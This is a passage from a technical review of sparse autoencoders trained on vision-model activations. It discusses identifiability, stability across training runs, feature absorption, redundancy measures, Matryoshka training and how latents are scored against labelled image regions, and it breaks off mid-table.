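The spark condition is less demanding and requires only that different codes with at most $k$ active latents produce different activations. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use it to argue that the dictionary itself can be unique. They adapt a theorem showing that, if the data are varied enough, any two dictionaries that meet the condition and reconstruct the data exactly with $k$ active latents can differ only in the order and scale of their latents. They argue that TopK SAEs nearly meet these requirements because training fixes the number of active latents and reduces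 the reconstruction error.

Practice is a long way from the theorem's assumptions. Beattie and colleagues' SAE left about a fifth of the variation in its activations unexplained, so its reconstruction was far from exact. The set of examples that the theorem uses contains

$$k\binom{n}{k}^2$$

codes for a dictionary of $n$ latents. This is about 940,000 for 16 latents with three active, and a number with more than 360 digits for 16,384 latents with 64 active. Much less data can be enough, though. Song and colleagues generated 50,000 activations from 16 random directions in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. TopK SAEs recovered the directions with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs with an L1 penalty. They had been given the correct number of latents and the correct $k$, neither of which anyone knows for DINOv3.

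Peng and colleagues drop the assumption that the number of factors and the number active at once are known. They suppose that $M$ factors, at most $K$ of them active at once, describe every activation exactly. They then prove that any smaller dictionary that describes the activations equally well must use at least twice as many active latents on some inputs. However, the proof requires inputs that cover every combination of $K$ factors, which no collection of photographs does.

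### Disentanglement is impossible without assumptions

Before SAEs became popular, researchers tried to learn disentangled representations directly from images. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible without inductive biases (built-in assumptions) about both the model and the data.

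Suppose two independent factors each follow a standard normal distribution. A plot of one against the other is a round cloud. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, each new coordinate mixes both factors. The cloud looks the same in either set of axes, so no amount of unlabelled data is enough to identify the original ones.

If the factors are sparse, meaning each is absent from most images, most points lie at the origin or along one of the two axes. Plotted, the points form visible arms, and only axes along those arms describe most points with a single number. The usual reply to the impossibility theorem is therefore that SAEs do have built-in assumptions, namely that activations are linear sums and that few terms in each sum are non-zero.

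The reply is correct, but the argument then holds only if those assumptions are true of the vision model. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, and Fel, Lubana and colleagues both accept that the theorem's lesson applies to SAEs. An SAE whose assumptions do not match how the model organises its activations will still return a sparse code, and its reconstruction error may be low. Similarly, Locatello and colleagues found in their experiments that methods enforced the properties their losses encouraged, but that it seemed impossible to identify the well-disentangled models without supervision.

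### Whether activations are sums of a few directions

The most detailed test on a vision model comes from Fel, Wang and colleagues, who trained an SAE with 32,000 latents on DINOv2's 768-dimensional activations. With an average of eight active latents per token, the SAE accounted for more than 88% of the variation. This is good evidence that sparse sums are a useful approximation, although the detailed results reveal problems.

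Three latents were active across the entire dataset, encoding whether a patch is on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. Every patch has a position, so position is not a sparse factor. The same should hold for brightness and distance from the camera, which every photograph also has. The premise that few factors are present at once fits objects and their parts much better than properties that are always present and vary only in degree.

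The directions were also less spread out than the hypothesis predicts. Training made the initially random dictionary more coherent, and some directions formed tight clusters. Part of this may come from using an archetypal SAE, which builds each decoder direction as a weighted average of real activations. Fel, Lubana and colleagues compared SAEs on DINOv2 and found a coherence of 0.97 for a relaxed archetypal SAE and 0.73 for an ordinary TopK SAE.

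Other pairs of latents, such as those for white and black shirts, pointed in almost opposite directions. Fel, Wang and colleagues state the condition in terms of absolute cosines, so these pairs violate it, but they do little harm to a non-negative code. When two opposite latents are active at once, their contributions mostly cancel, so the L1 penalty leaves one of them at zero.

A deeper objection is that the patch tokens within one image form a smooth, connected set with few dimensions, even after removing the components that encode position. Fel, Wang and colleagues think this looks more like blending between landmarks than like switching separate factors on and off. They propose the Minkowski representation hypothesis, in which a token is a sum of several blends. For example, one blend might be close to "rabbit" among animals, another to "brown" among colours and a third to "fluffy" among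 textures. Attention produces such sums because each head outputs a weighted average of vectors and the layer adds the heads' outputs.

On this view, a concept is a region around a landmark. Moving an activation towards the "rabbit" landmark makes it more rabbit-like, but moving further in the same direction takes it away from anything the model normally produces. Fel, Wang and colleagues also show that many different sets of blends can produce the same set of activations. If the hypothesis is right, one layer's activations are therefore generally not enough to identify the true blends.

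They call their evidence preliminary, and one comparison is weaker than it looks. Reconstructing tokens as blends of ten landmarks gave a lower error than the SAE did, but the method fitted ten landmarks to each image separately, while the SAE used one dictionary for all of ImageNet. If the 261 tokens of a single image already lie close to a low-dimensional set, ten points chosen for that image should reconstruct them well whether or not the hypothesis is true.

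Recovery is harder to define for concepts that vary continuously, such as hue, even if activations are sums of directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes two ways to capture such a concept. An SAE can use a fixed group of latents whose combinations contain all of the concept's variation, while a point-based method places enough landmarks to trace the concept's shape. Because an SAE can represent hue with a whole group of latents, someone who searches for a single "hue" latent may wrongly conclude that the SAE has missed it.

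### What a single encoder step can find

An SAE computes its code in a single encoder pass, so even with a perfect dictionary it can miss the code that sparse coding's slower search would find. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the amortisation gap.

The three-factor example shows why the gap exists. For an activation $(x_1, x_2)$, the cheapest exact non-negative code gives "striped" the strength

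$$z_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 + 0.58\,|x_2|)$$

A latent in a ReLU SAE can only compute $\max(0,\ w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b)$, and no choice of weights reproduces the absolute value. The latent can give the correct value for red striped objects or for round striped objects, but not for both.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified SAE with no offsets and the same weights for encoding and decoding. The paper proves that, for arrangements like this one, an optimal SAE scores each factor by projecting the activation onto the factor's direction. One of its examples uses the same triangle of directions with strengths (0.7, 0.5, 0.3). The table compares this SAE's code with the sparsest exact code for three objects.

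| True strengths (striped, red, round) | Cheapest exact non-negative code | Code from one encoder step |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| (0.8, 0.8, 0) | (0.8, 0.8, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 0) |
| (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.2, 0) | (0.3, 0, 0) |

With one factor present, the encoder is exactly right, and with two equal factors it activates the right latents at half strength. In the last row it loses both redness and roundness. The roundness was already missing from the activation, and no sparse code could recover it, but the redness is lost because of the encoder. Cui and colleagues prove more generally that this kind of SAE recovers every factor when factors are so rare that an input almost never contains two, and that recovery can fail otherwise. To reduce such failures, they propose giving less weight in the reconstruction loss to coordinates that mix more factors.

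Real SAEs have separate encoder weights and offsets, and many more dimensions in which to keep factors apart. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.03, but these small overlaps add up. If 64 factors with random directions are present at equal strength, the interference on the score of an absent factor is typically about a quarter of that strength. A suitable threshold can remove most of this interference, but it may also zero out factors that are only weakly present.

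The type of threshold also determines which concepts an SAE can isolate. Hindupur and colleagues describe the region of activation space where each latent is active. For ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, this region is one side of a flat boundary, so a single latent can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates it from everything else. In a TopK SAE, only the k largest latents stay active, which allows more flexible regions that depend mainly on an activation's direction. But TopK uses the same number of latents for every input, which suits a model only if its concepts all need about the same number.

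Hindupur and colleagues confirmed these predictions on artificial data. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of at most 0.5 for a cluster that no flat boundary could separate, compared with 1 for a separable cluster. In another test, the number of dimensions along which each of five clusters varied ranged from 6 to 126. TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variation only when $k$ exceeded its number of dimensions. The experiments did not include BatchTopK, which was designed to relax this rigidity.

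They also built an SAE called SpaDE, which activates latents according to their distance from an activation. On DINOv2 activations for photographs from ten classes, the best SpaDE latents matched the classes better than those of the other SAEs, and matched four classes perfectly. This is weak evidence about typical SAEs, because the dictionary was not overcomplete (200 latents for 768-dimensional activations) and each image belonged to exactly one class.

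### Whether repeated training finds the same latents

If there is one sparse solution and training finds it, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights should learn the same latents. Comparing two such SAEs tests several of the premises together and doesn't require knowing the true factors.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran the test on language models. They matched the latents of two SAEs one to one so that the paired directions were as similar as possible overall. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. In an SAE with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents were shared. In an SAE with about 33,000 latents trained on a smaller model, 42% were. Across nine runs on the smaller model,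 about 35% of latents appeared in only one run.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss function's many local optima. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. Agreement fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training.

The same problem occurs in vision models. Fel, Lubana and colleagues trained SAEs with 2,000 latents on DINOv2 and measured the average cosine between paired decoder directions across four runs. The average was 0.54 for TopK and 0.71 for the older L1 method. Their relaxed archetypal SAE reached 0.93 and still explained 89% of the variation, almost the same as TopK.

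This improvement in stability may come more from where training starts than from finding a true dictionary. An archetypal SAE builds its directions from a fixed set of cluster centres, and the published code starts each latent at one of those centres instead of a random vector. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) reports that Brzozowski and Chung traced the method's stability to its initialisation and to the metric used to score it. Restricting what an SAE can learn will make its runs agree more, whether or not the restriction is correct.

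Song and colleagues are more optimistic about ordinary SAEs. They report an average similarity of 0.80 between TopK runs on language-model activations, and they want researchers to measure consistency routinely. Their average is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 30%, which is the share of latents that recur. TopK was much more stable than L1 in Song and colleagues' synthetic test, but less stable on DINOv2 and on the language models that Paulo and Belrose studied. One plausible reason is that the synthetic test gave TopK the correct number of active factors, whereas a wrong $k$ forces an SAE to merge factors or add spurious ones.

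Two latents with matching directions can still behave differently, since they may add the same vector on different patches. Li therefore removed a latent's contribution and let the rest of the vision model run, did the same for its counterpart from another run, and compared the two effects. A pair passed if the squared distance between the effects was at most a quarter of the first effect's squared size.

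| Vision model and layer | Latents | Average active per token | Pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 70% |

SigLIP is an image encoder trained with captions, like CLIP. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches, so these agreements are not accidental. But at layer 6, 512 pairs had cosines above 0.7 for both their encoder and decoder directions, and 208 of them still failed.

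Most of the failures can't be explained by one run dividing a latent into several. When Li tried to reproduce each latent's contribution with a weighted combination of all the latents in the other SAE, the number of passing pairs at layer 6 rose only from 304 to 345 out of 2,560. The SAEs trained on just 4,000 images, so larger training sets might give better agreement. The sparsest SAEs agreed most, as expected from the argument for sparsity, but the three settings also differ in model, layer or dictionary size.

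Peng and colleagues explain how SAEs could be unstable even if the underlying factors are fixed. They prove that, if such factors exist, a nearly optimal dictionary with suitable sparsity will recover the most common ones first, and that larger dictionaries will recover more of them. An SAE too small for all the factors has no unique way to handle the rare ones, so two SAEs can learn different features for those while learning the same features for the rest.

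They tested this on two large embedding models, which turn texts into vectors, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. Principal components computed from different collections shared at most 15%, and usually almost none, so similarity between the collections does not by itself explain the overlap. More common features were more likely to persist.

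These results rule out the most pessimistic reading of the earlier work, that every SAE learns its own arbitrary features, but they do not establish that most latents in a large SAE are stable. Seventy percent of 4,096 is about 2,900 directions, or 2% of the largest dictionary. The matching criterion was also looser than Paulo and Belrose's because it left out the encoder. The theorem assumes that training comes close to the lowest possible loss, and its guarantee covers only a small share of a large dictionary. For example, if the frequency of factors falls with the square of their rank, the guaranteed number grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size.

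Paulo and Belrose's data fit this account fairly well, since their most frequently active latents tended to recur in all nine runs and their rarest tended not to. For vision, this is a reason to trust common latents more than rare ones, and to train more than one SAE before treating a rare latent as a discovery. Peng and colleagues tested mainly on text, but one of their models also accepts images, and they report that its colour latents work across colour codes, text and images.

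### Whether the directions are the ones people want

A stable latent can still represent a property nobody was looking for, such as being on the left of the image. Unstable latents can also be easy to interpret. Many that Paulo and Belrose found in only one run had clear meanings, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A clear label is therefore poor evidence that a latent is one of the model's own basic units.

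Fel, Lubana and colleagues tested SAEs on factors they chose themselves. They made collages of four different objects, such as gems, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and passed the collages through vision models. They then trained SAEs with exactly one latent per object and measured how accurately they could detect each object using the best single latent and threshold.

On DINOv2, TopK SAEs scored 81% on average and L1 SAEs scored 80%. Principal component analysis, which does not look for sparse codes, also scored 80%. Always answering "absent" would be right 80% of the time with 20 objects and 56% of the time with nine, so these scores are less impressive than they sound. Archetypal SAEs reached 95%. Sparsity alone gave almost no advantage over principal component analysis, even though the factors were rare and separate and varied independently, which should have suited sparsity well.

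The same researchers compared decoder directions with the directions that image classifiers use to recognise ImageNet classes. For ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, the average cosine similarity between each class direction and the closest TopK latent was about 0.17, and it stayed there as the dictionary grew from 512 latents to 32,000. A relaxed archetypal SAE reached 0.56 at the largest size. A class direction may combine several legitimate factors, so a perfect match should not be expected. But if the TopK SAEs had matched poorly only because their dictionaries were too small, a dictionary about 60 times larger should have improved the match.

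## What counts as redundancy, and whether the latents have less of it

Redundancy is the repetition of information across several coordinates. It can occur without entanglement, which is the mixing of information within a single coordinate, and vice versa. It is hard to say whether SAE latents are less redundant than a vision model's own coordinates, partly because researchers use "redundancy" for at least four properties. An SAE can improve one of them while making another worse.

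### Four meanings of redundancy

Linear redundancy means that most of a code's variance lies along a few directions. To measure it, one computes the covariance matrix of the code's $d$ entries over many inputs and sorts its eigenvalues, $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$. Each eigenvalue is the variance along one principal component. The first $k$ components hold a share

$$R(k) = \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d}$$

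of the total. If this share is close to one for a $k$ much smaller than $d$, a linear formula can rebuild most of the code from $k$ numbers.

Statistical dependence is broader. It covers any relation, linear or not, that makes some entries predictable from others. Total correlation measures it:

$$\text{TC}(z) = \sum_{i} H(z_i) - H(z)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the average number of bits needed to record a quantity. Recording the entries separately never takes fewer bits than recording them together, and the difference is zero only if the entries are independent. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow called a code with independent entries factorial, and proposed such codes as a goal of sensory processing. In a factorial code, the probability of any combination is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so a combination that occurs more often than expected is easy to notice.

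Dictionary overlap is a property of the SAE's decoder, not of the code it produces. For two latents with decoder directions $d_i$ and $d_j$, it is the cosine

$$\cos(d_i, d_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\lVert d_i \rVert\, \lVert d_j \rVert}$$

A cosine near one means both latents add almost the same vector to the reconstruction. A common cut-off for calling a pair redundant is 0.7, far above the typical cosine between random directions.

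Task redundancy depends on what someone wants to predict. For a label $Y$, it uses the conditional mutual information

$$I(Y; z_j \mid z_{-j}) = H(Y \mid z_{-j}) - H(Y \mid z)$$

where $z_{-j}$ is the code without entry $j$. If the value is zero, entry $j$ adds nothing about the label to what the other entries already provide. This holds for only one entry at a time. Two identical latents both score zero, yet deleting both could make the label impossible to predict.

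### How redundant dense embeddings are

Dong, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *RePack then Refine*, measured the linear redundancy of DINOv3-B because they wanted smaller inputs for an image generator. DINOv3-B turns each patch of 16 by 16 pixels, which has 768 colour values, into 768 numbers, so the embedding contains as many numbers as the image. They applied PCA to embeddings of ImageNet photographs and found that the curve of explained variance bends sharply near 32 components. The first 32 of the 768 components explain about 77% of the variance.

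Dong and colleagues' own classification test suggests that the remaining 23% of the variance contains much more than the texture noise to which they largely attribute it. A linear probe on all 768 numbers classified 82.6% of validation images correctly, while a probe on the first 32 components classified 56.1% correctly. The discarded components vary little, but they carry information about the class that the first 32 do not, so they are not redundant for this task.

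Dong and colleagues also treat 56.1% as the best that any linear projection to 32 dimensions could achieve. The theorem they cite guarantees only that PCA has the lowest reconstruction error, not that it separates classes best, so a projection chosen using labels might do better.

The 77% figure may not hold for other versions of DINOv3, or even for other ways of running the analysis. Beattie and colleagues needed 256 components to keep about 71% of the variance in the larger ViT-L/16. Model size may explain some of this gap. The choice of data may also contribute, since Dong and colleagues describe their data matrix in one place as having a row for each patch of a single feature map, and in another as having rows from the whole dataset. Patches from one photograph resemble each other, so they need fewer components than patches from thousands of photographs.

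### Why removing correlation does not disentangle

PCA produces uncorrelated coordinates, but they can still be redundant and entangled. Suppose stripes have the direction (1, 0) and redness has the direction (0.6, 0.8). Each factor is present in 10% of images, independently of the other and always with strength one. Because the factors are equally common, the first principal component points halfway between their directions and the second is at right angles to it, so both coordinates depend on both factors.

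| Object | Share of images | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 81% | 0 | 0 |
| striped | 9% | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| red | 9% | 0.89 | -0.45 |
| striped and red | 1% | 1.79 | 0 |

PCA removes the correlation between the components, but each component responds to both factors. The first measures stripes plus redness, and the second measures stripes minus redness. The components are also dependent, because whenever the second is not zero, the first must be 0.89. Their total correlation, which measures dependence, is 0.68 bits, up from 0.47 bits for the two original coordinates.

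A code with one entry for stripes and one for redness would have a total correlation of zero. An SAE can produce that code because its decoder directions may form any angle, but a rotation cannot, because the stripe and redness directions here are not at right angles.

Even a perfectly factorial code need not have entries that match the factors, as Locatello and colleagues' impossibility theorem implies.

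### A longer code with fewer active entries

An SAE appears to make redundancy worse because its code is longer than the embedding it describes. Beattie and colleagues' code is 16 times as long, as is the code in *CFM* (2026), whose SAE turns 512 numbers for each CLIP patch into 8,192.

In 1994 David Field distinguished compact codes from sparse codes. A compact code represents the whole dataset with as few entries as possible, and PCA is the standard way to get one. A sparse code may have many entries, but uses as few as possible for each input. Field argued that sparse coding moves redundancy from the relations between entries into the entries themselves, since each one becomes highly predictable by being nearly always zero. In Beattie and colleagues' TopK SAE, the average latent is active on 0.4% of patches, so its on-off state carries about 0.04 bits out of a possible 1.

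Storage gives a rough check on whether the longer code is wasteful. At 16 bits per number, the 1,024 numbers for a DINOv3 patch take 16,384 bits. The SAE's code takes about 1,600 bits: about 600 to record which 64 latents are active and 1,024 to record their strengths. The 256 principal components that reconstructed the same activations less accurately take 4,096 bits. The SAE needs a much larger dictionary, but it is stored only once.

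This advantage depends on how sparse the code is. Beattie and colleagues' plain ReLU SAE has 379 active latents per patch, and their strengths alone would take about 6,100 bits. A bigger dictionary does not necessarily have many more active latents. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on the language model GPT-2 Small. As the dictionary grew 128-fold, the average number of active latents rose only from 35 to 44, while the squared reconstruction error fell by more than half.

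In *Conceptualizing Embeddings*, Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026) argue that expanding the embedding is unnecessary and introduces redundancy. Their method, CEDAR, keeps the embedding at its original length and rotates its axes. Unlike PCA, it chooses the rotation that allows each embedding to be best reconstructed from its own $k$ largest coordinates. The new axes are at right angles, so they have no dictionary overlap. In user studies on embeddings from CoCa, an image-and-text model, people preferred the concepts that CEDAR assigned to images over those from a Matryoshka SAE.

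That result suggests that some entanglement in these embeddings comes only from badly placed axes. But no rotation could separate stripes from redness in the example above, or provide more directions than the embedding has dimensions. CEDAR also keeps both large positive and large negative coordinates, so a single axis can stand for two opposite things.

### How SAEs create redundancy of their own

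Suppose a vision model represents every dog with one direction, $d_{\text{dog}}$, and adds another direction for the breed. A poodle's activation is then $d_{\text{dog}} + d_{\text{poodle}}$. Most people would want a "dog" latent that is active on every dog and one latent for each breed. The sparsity penalty can lead an SAE away from this code in three ways.

In feature splitting, separate latents for poodles, beagles and huskies replace a single "dog" latent, so anyone who wants to find all dogs has to combine these latents. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a simple case in a language-model SAE, where one latent responded to tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another to tokens starting with a capital "L". They don't consider this much of a problem, because both latents are easy to find and the finer distinction is sometimes useful.

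Feature absorption is harder to spot. The "dog" latent still activates on other dogs but not on poodles, because the "poodle" latent now points along $d_{\text{dog}} + d_{\text{poodle}}$ and represents both features. Using one active latent instead of two makes the code sparser without worsening the reconstruction. The images that activate the "dog" latent most strongly all show dogs, so someone looking at them won't notice that poodles are missing.

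Chanin and colleagues showed the cause in a toy experiment with four features whose directions were at right angles to one another. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly. When one feature could occur only together with another, as poodles occur only with dogs, the latent for the general feature stopped activating whenever the specific feature was present. The other two features were unaffected.

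They found the same pattern in the language model Gemma-2-2B. One latent seemed to detect tokens that start with "s", but it did not activate on the word "short". A latent specific to "short" activated instead. Removing the part of that latent's direction that encodes the first letter also removed its effect on the model's spelling answer, which is good evidence that it was supplying the first-letter information in place of the general latent. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, and it was more frequent in wider and sparser ones.

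Composite latents combine factors that do not imply each other. Suppose the dogs are also white, brown or black, and colour is independent of breed. Six latents, three for breed and three for colour, can describe every dog with two active at a time. A larger dictionary can instead have nine latents, one for each combination, such as "white poodle" or "black husky", so that only one is active for each dog. Leask and colleagues make the same argument with coloured shapes.

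To test for composites, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, which had 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" had only 2,304 entries and used about four of them for each direction, yet it explained 55% of the variation. For comparison, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain less than a tenth of a random vector of the same dimension. The entries for the Albert Einstein latent included science, famous people and Germany. A language model that saw only the descriptions of a latent's entries picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time. A good part of the larger dictionary therefore consists of combinations of these entries, although 45% of the variation remains unexplained.

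### Absorption lowers some kinds of redundancy

The poodle example can show how absorption affects each measure. Suppose that 10% of images contain a dog and 2% contain a poodle, that the two directions are at right angles, and that the latents make no mistakes.

| | "Dog" active on all dogs | "Dog" silent on poodles |
|---|---|---|
| Latents active on a poodle | 2 | 1 |
| Dependence between the two latents' on-off states | 0.069 bits | 0.002 bits |
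| Cosine between their decoder directions | 0 | 0.71 |
| What "poodle" adds to "dog" about whether there is a dog | 0 bits | 0.139 bits |

Absorption almost eliminates the statistical dependence between the latents. It also makes the "poodle" latent necessary for detecting dogs, which reduces task redundancy. The code with absorption is therefore less redundant by both measures, though people would find it harder to use. A general latent and a specific latent must depend on each other, because every poodle is a dog, so a code that has both will have some redundancy.

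Only dictionary overlap detects the problem here, and the cosine is just above the usual cut-off. In practice, this measure can miss absorption. The "short" latent had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction for words starting with "s", but it compensated by activating about five times as strongly as the general latent normally would. A dictionary can therefore have no pair with a cosine above 0.7 and still have many latents with gaps in what they detect.

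### How often latents duplicate each other

Leask and colleagues tested how overlap affects reconstruction by adding single latents from an SAE with 1,536 latents to one with 768. A latent usually improved the reconstruction if its cosine with every existing latent was below 0.7. If its cosine with any existing latent was higher, it usually made the reconstruction worse, because the SAE then added the same information twice. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 were new and 879 resembled at least one latent in the smaller SAE. That is 111 more than the 768 matches expected if the larger SAE had kept every old latent and added only new ones, so doubling the size of this small SAE caused only modest duplication.

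In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) counted duplicate latents within each of more than 600 SAEs, all from language models ranging from a tiny model trained on children's stories to Gemma-2-2B. They ranked latents by dominance, a latent's share of the total activation on an input, averaged over inputs. In standard ReLU SAEs, 26.1% of the ten most dominant latents had a decoder cosine similarity above 0.7 with another latent in the most dominant quarter of the dictionary.

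The often-quoted 26.1% counts only redundant partners in the most dominant quarter of latents. Counting partners from all four quarters raises the figure to 93.3%, but may include some that hardly ever activate. Only 0.2% to 3.8% of all latents in the most dominant quarter had a redundant partner, depending on the type of SAE. Duplication is therefore rare in the dictionary as a whole but common among the few latents that contribute most to each reconstruction.

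The rate of redundancy also varies greatly between models. In the widest ReLU SAEs on the children's-story model, 28.6% of the most dominant quarter of latents had redundant partners, while the rates for larger models were much lower. Assuming any particular rate for DINOv3 would therefore be unwise.

Training can leave duplicate latents in an SAE if they activate on different inputs. Two latents that always activate together and add the same vector waste part of the sparsity budget, so training favors merging them. Two latents that add the same vector on different inputs use no more of the budget than a single latent would. Zhang and Wang call this pattern feature sharding. In one SAE, for example, one latent responded to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". They activated on 316 and 57 tokens respectively, with only seven in common. Their decoder directions had a cosine of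 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations changed its predictions in nearly the same way.

Sharding is only part of the explanation, since only 21.5% of the pairs with similar decoder directions activated at largely separate positions. In another 15.3%, one latent's positions lay mostly within the other's, as one would expect of latents for "dog" and "poodle" without absorption. The remaining pairs, nearly two thirds, fit neither pattern. Decoder cosine is also an imperfect guide to what a latent means or does, as Li's comparison of training runs showed for vision models. In Zhang and Wang's SAEs, the similarity between written descriptions of two latents rose with their decoder cosine, but the rank correlation was only 0.42.

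### What Matryoshka training changes

Matryoshka training encourages the "dog" latent to stay active on poodles. Suppose "dog" is in the first group of latents, which must reconstruct the activation alone, and "poodle" is not. If "dog" were inactive on poodles, that group's error would increase. The "poodle" latent then needs to add only what distinguishes poodles from other dogs. Bussmann and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with general and specific features, where an ordinary SAE showed absorption and a Matryoshka SAE of the same size recovered the true features.

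*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adapts the method to the vision-language model CLIP. The SAE in *CFM* also uses it, dividing 8,192 latents into six groups, with about 65 in the first and more than half in the last. Protection against absorption depends on where the group boundaries fall. If "dog" and "poodle" end up in the same group, nothing prevents absorption between them.

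Zhang and Wang's counts allow a comparison on language models. BatchTopK is the fairest baseline for Matryoshka because the two had nearly the same number of active latents.

| Type of SAE | Median L0 | Top 10 latents with a redundant partner | Top 100 latents with a redundant partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ReLU | 354 | 93.3% | 71.4% |
| TopK | 100 | 68.8% | 20.9% |
| BatchTopK | 49 | 65.7% | 18.5% |
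| Matryoshka | 50 | 33.6% | 3.6% |

These percentages include partners anywhere in the dictionary. Matryoshka training roughly halved duplication among the ten most dominant latents and cut it by four fifths among the top hundred. The improvement over standard ReLU SAEs looks even larger, but the ReLU SAEs were much less sparse, which may explain part of the difference.

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, report that latents in the same group can still be redundant or composite. They retrained a Matryoshka SAE with about 65,000 latents over seven cycles. After each cycle they kept the latents from its most general part that mattered most to the language model's predictions. Only 197 latents were selected in both of the last two cycles. One plausible reason is that many of the others can replace each other, although unstable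 training could have the same effect.

Matryoshka training takes more computation because every group needs its own reconstruction. It also loses some of the sparsity gained through absorption. A poodle now activates two latents instead of one, which leaves fewer for the rest of the image if the total is fixed. This probably hurts reconstruction, but the loss need not be large. Martin-Linares and Ling describe the method's reconstruction on Gemma-2-2B as competitive, and a Matryoshka SAE did best among the variants that Beattie and colleagues tried on DINOv3.

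### How vision latents compare with the embedding

Dictionary overlap is the clearest comparison, and by this measure SAE latents are more redundant than the embedding's own axes. The axes are at right angles, so every pair has a cosine of zero. An overcomplete dictionary has more directions than dimensions, so some of them must overlap. Fel, Lubana and colleagues measured coherences from 0.56 to 0.84 for standard SAEs on DINOv2, but coherence reflects only the most similar pair in each dictionary. The SAE at 0.56 therefore had no redundant pairs by the 0.7 standard, while the one at 0.84 had at least one and possibly thousands. No one seems to have published a count like Zhang and Wang's for vision SAEs.

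Linear redundancy could well be lower in the latents than in the embedding, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of $R(k)$ for a vision SAE's code. Latents that are rarely active and nearly uncorrelated would spread the variance over many directions, but a few latents that are active on every patch, such as the position latents in DINOv2, could concentrate it in a few. In Zhang and Wang's language-model SAEs, the ten most frequently active latents typically accounted for 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and in some SAEs more than 30%.

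Nobody appears to have measured total correlation on vision SAEs either. Estimating the joint entropy of 16,384 latents is impractical, but one could measure dependence between pairs. The result would need careful interpretation, because absorption can lower dependence, as the poodle example shows. Wheels and cars also occur together, so accurate latents for them should remain dependent.

*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* (2026) provides some direct evidence on task redundancy in CLIP, SigLIP and related models. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues trained SAEs on image and text embeddings together, with a small extra loss term that encourages the same latents to respond to an image and its caption. Many latents still responded only to images or only to text. Removing these did not harm the models' performance at matching images with text, so as a group they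 were redundant for that task. Some can still be useful for other tasks, such as detecting cropping artefacts, because they carry information that captions lack.

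## Whether latents match objects, parts and attributes in images

Calling a latent salient can mean three things. It may be visible to a person, meaning that someone can see what the images that activate it most have in common. It may be localised, meaning that it is active on the patches that contain a thing and inactive elsewhere. Or the model may use it, meaning that changing the latent changes the model's output. These properties don't always go together. For example, DINOv2's latent for the left side of the image is perfectly localised, but hardly anyone describing a photograph would mention it.

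Researchers have to intervene on the model to find out whether it uses a latent. They can test visibility and localisation just by correlating the latent's activations with labels or judgements that people supply, and nearly all the tests below do this.

### Scoring latents on labelled scenes

Beattie and colleagues tested localisation directly by comparing the latents of their ImageNet-trained SAEs with the labelled regions in ADE20K scenes. Each patch belongs to one of 151 classes, such as "person", "road" or "toilet".

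For every pair of latent $i$ and class $c$, they fitted a classifier whose only input was the latent's activation $z_i$:

$$P(\text{patch belongs to } c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w z_i + b)}}$$

They then kept the latent with the lowest loss for each class. If several latents jointly represent a class, this method gives a poor score even when the whole code identifies the class perfectly. Beattie and colleagues consider this appropriate because someone looking for unknown features has to understand them one at a time.

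Their main score is average precision. They sort all the validation patches by the classifier's output, from highest to lowest. At each patch of the right class, they compute the share of patches so far that belong to that class, and then they average these shares. A perfect latent scores 1. A random ordering scores roughly the class's share of all patches, which averages about 0.007 over 151 classes.

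They also measured purity and coverage. Purity measures how many of the 16 patches that activate a latent most strongly have the same label. Coverage is the share of classes whose best latent has an average precision of at least 0.3.

The baselines were PCA, K-means and SemiNMF, all older unsupervised methods. K-means sorts patches into clusters and replaces each patch with the centre of its cluster. SemiNMF, like an SAE, adds up directions with non-negative strengths, but has no sparsity penalty.

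| Method and encoder | Reconstruction error (NMSE) | Mean average precision | Purity | Classes covered, of 151 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
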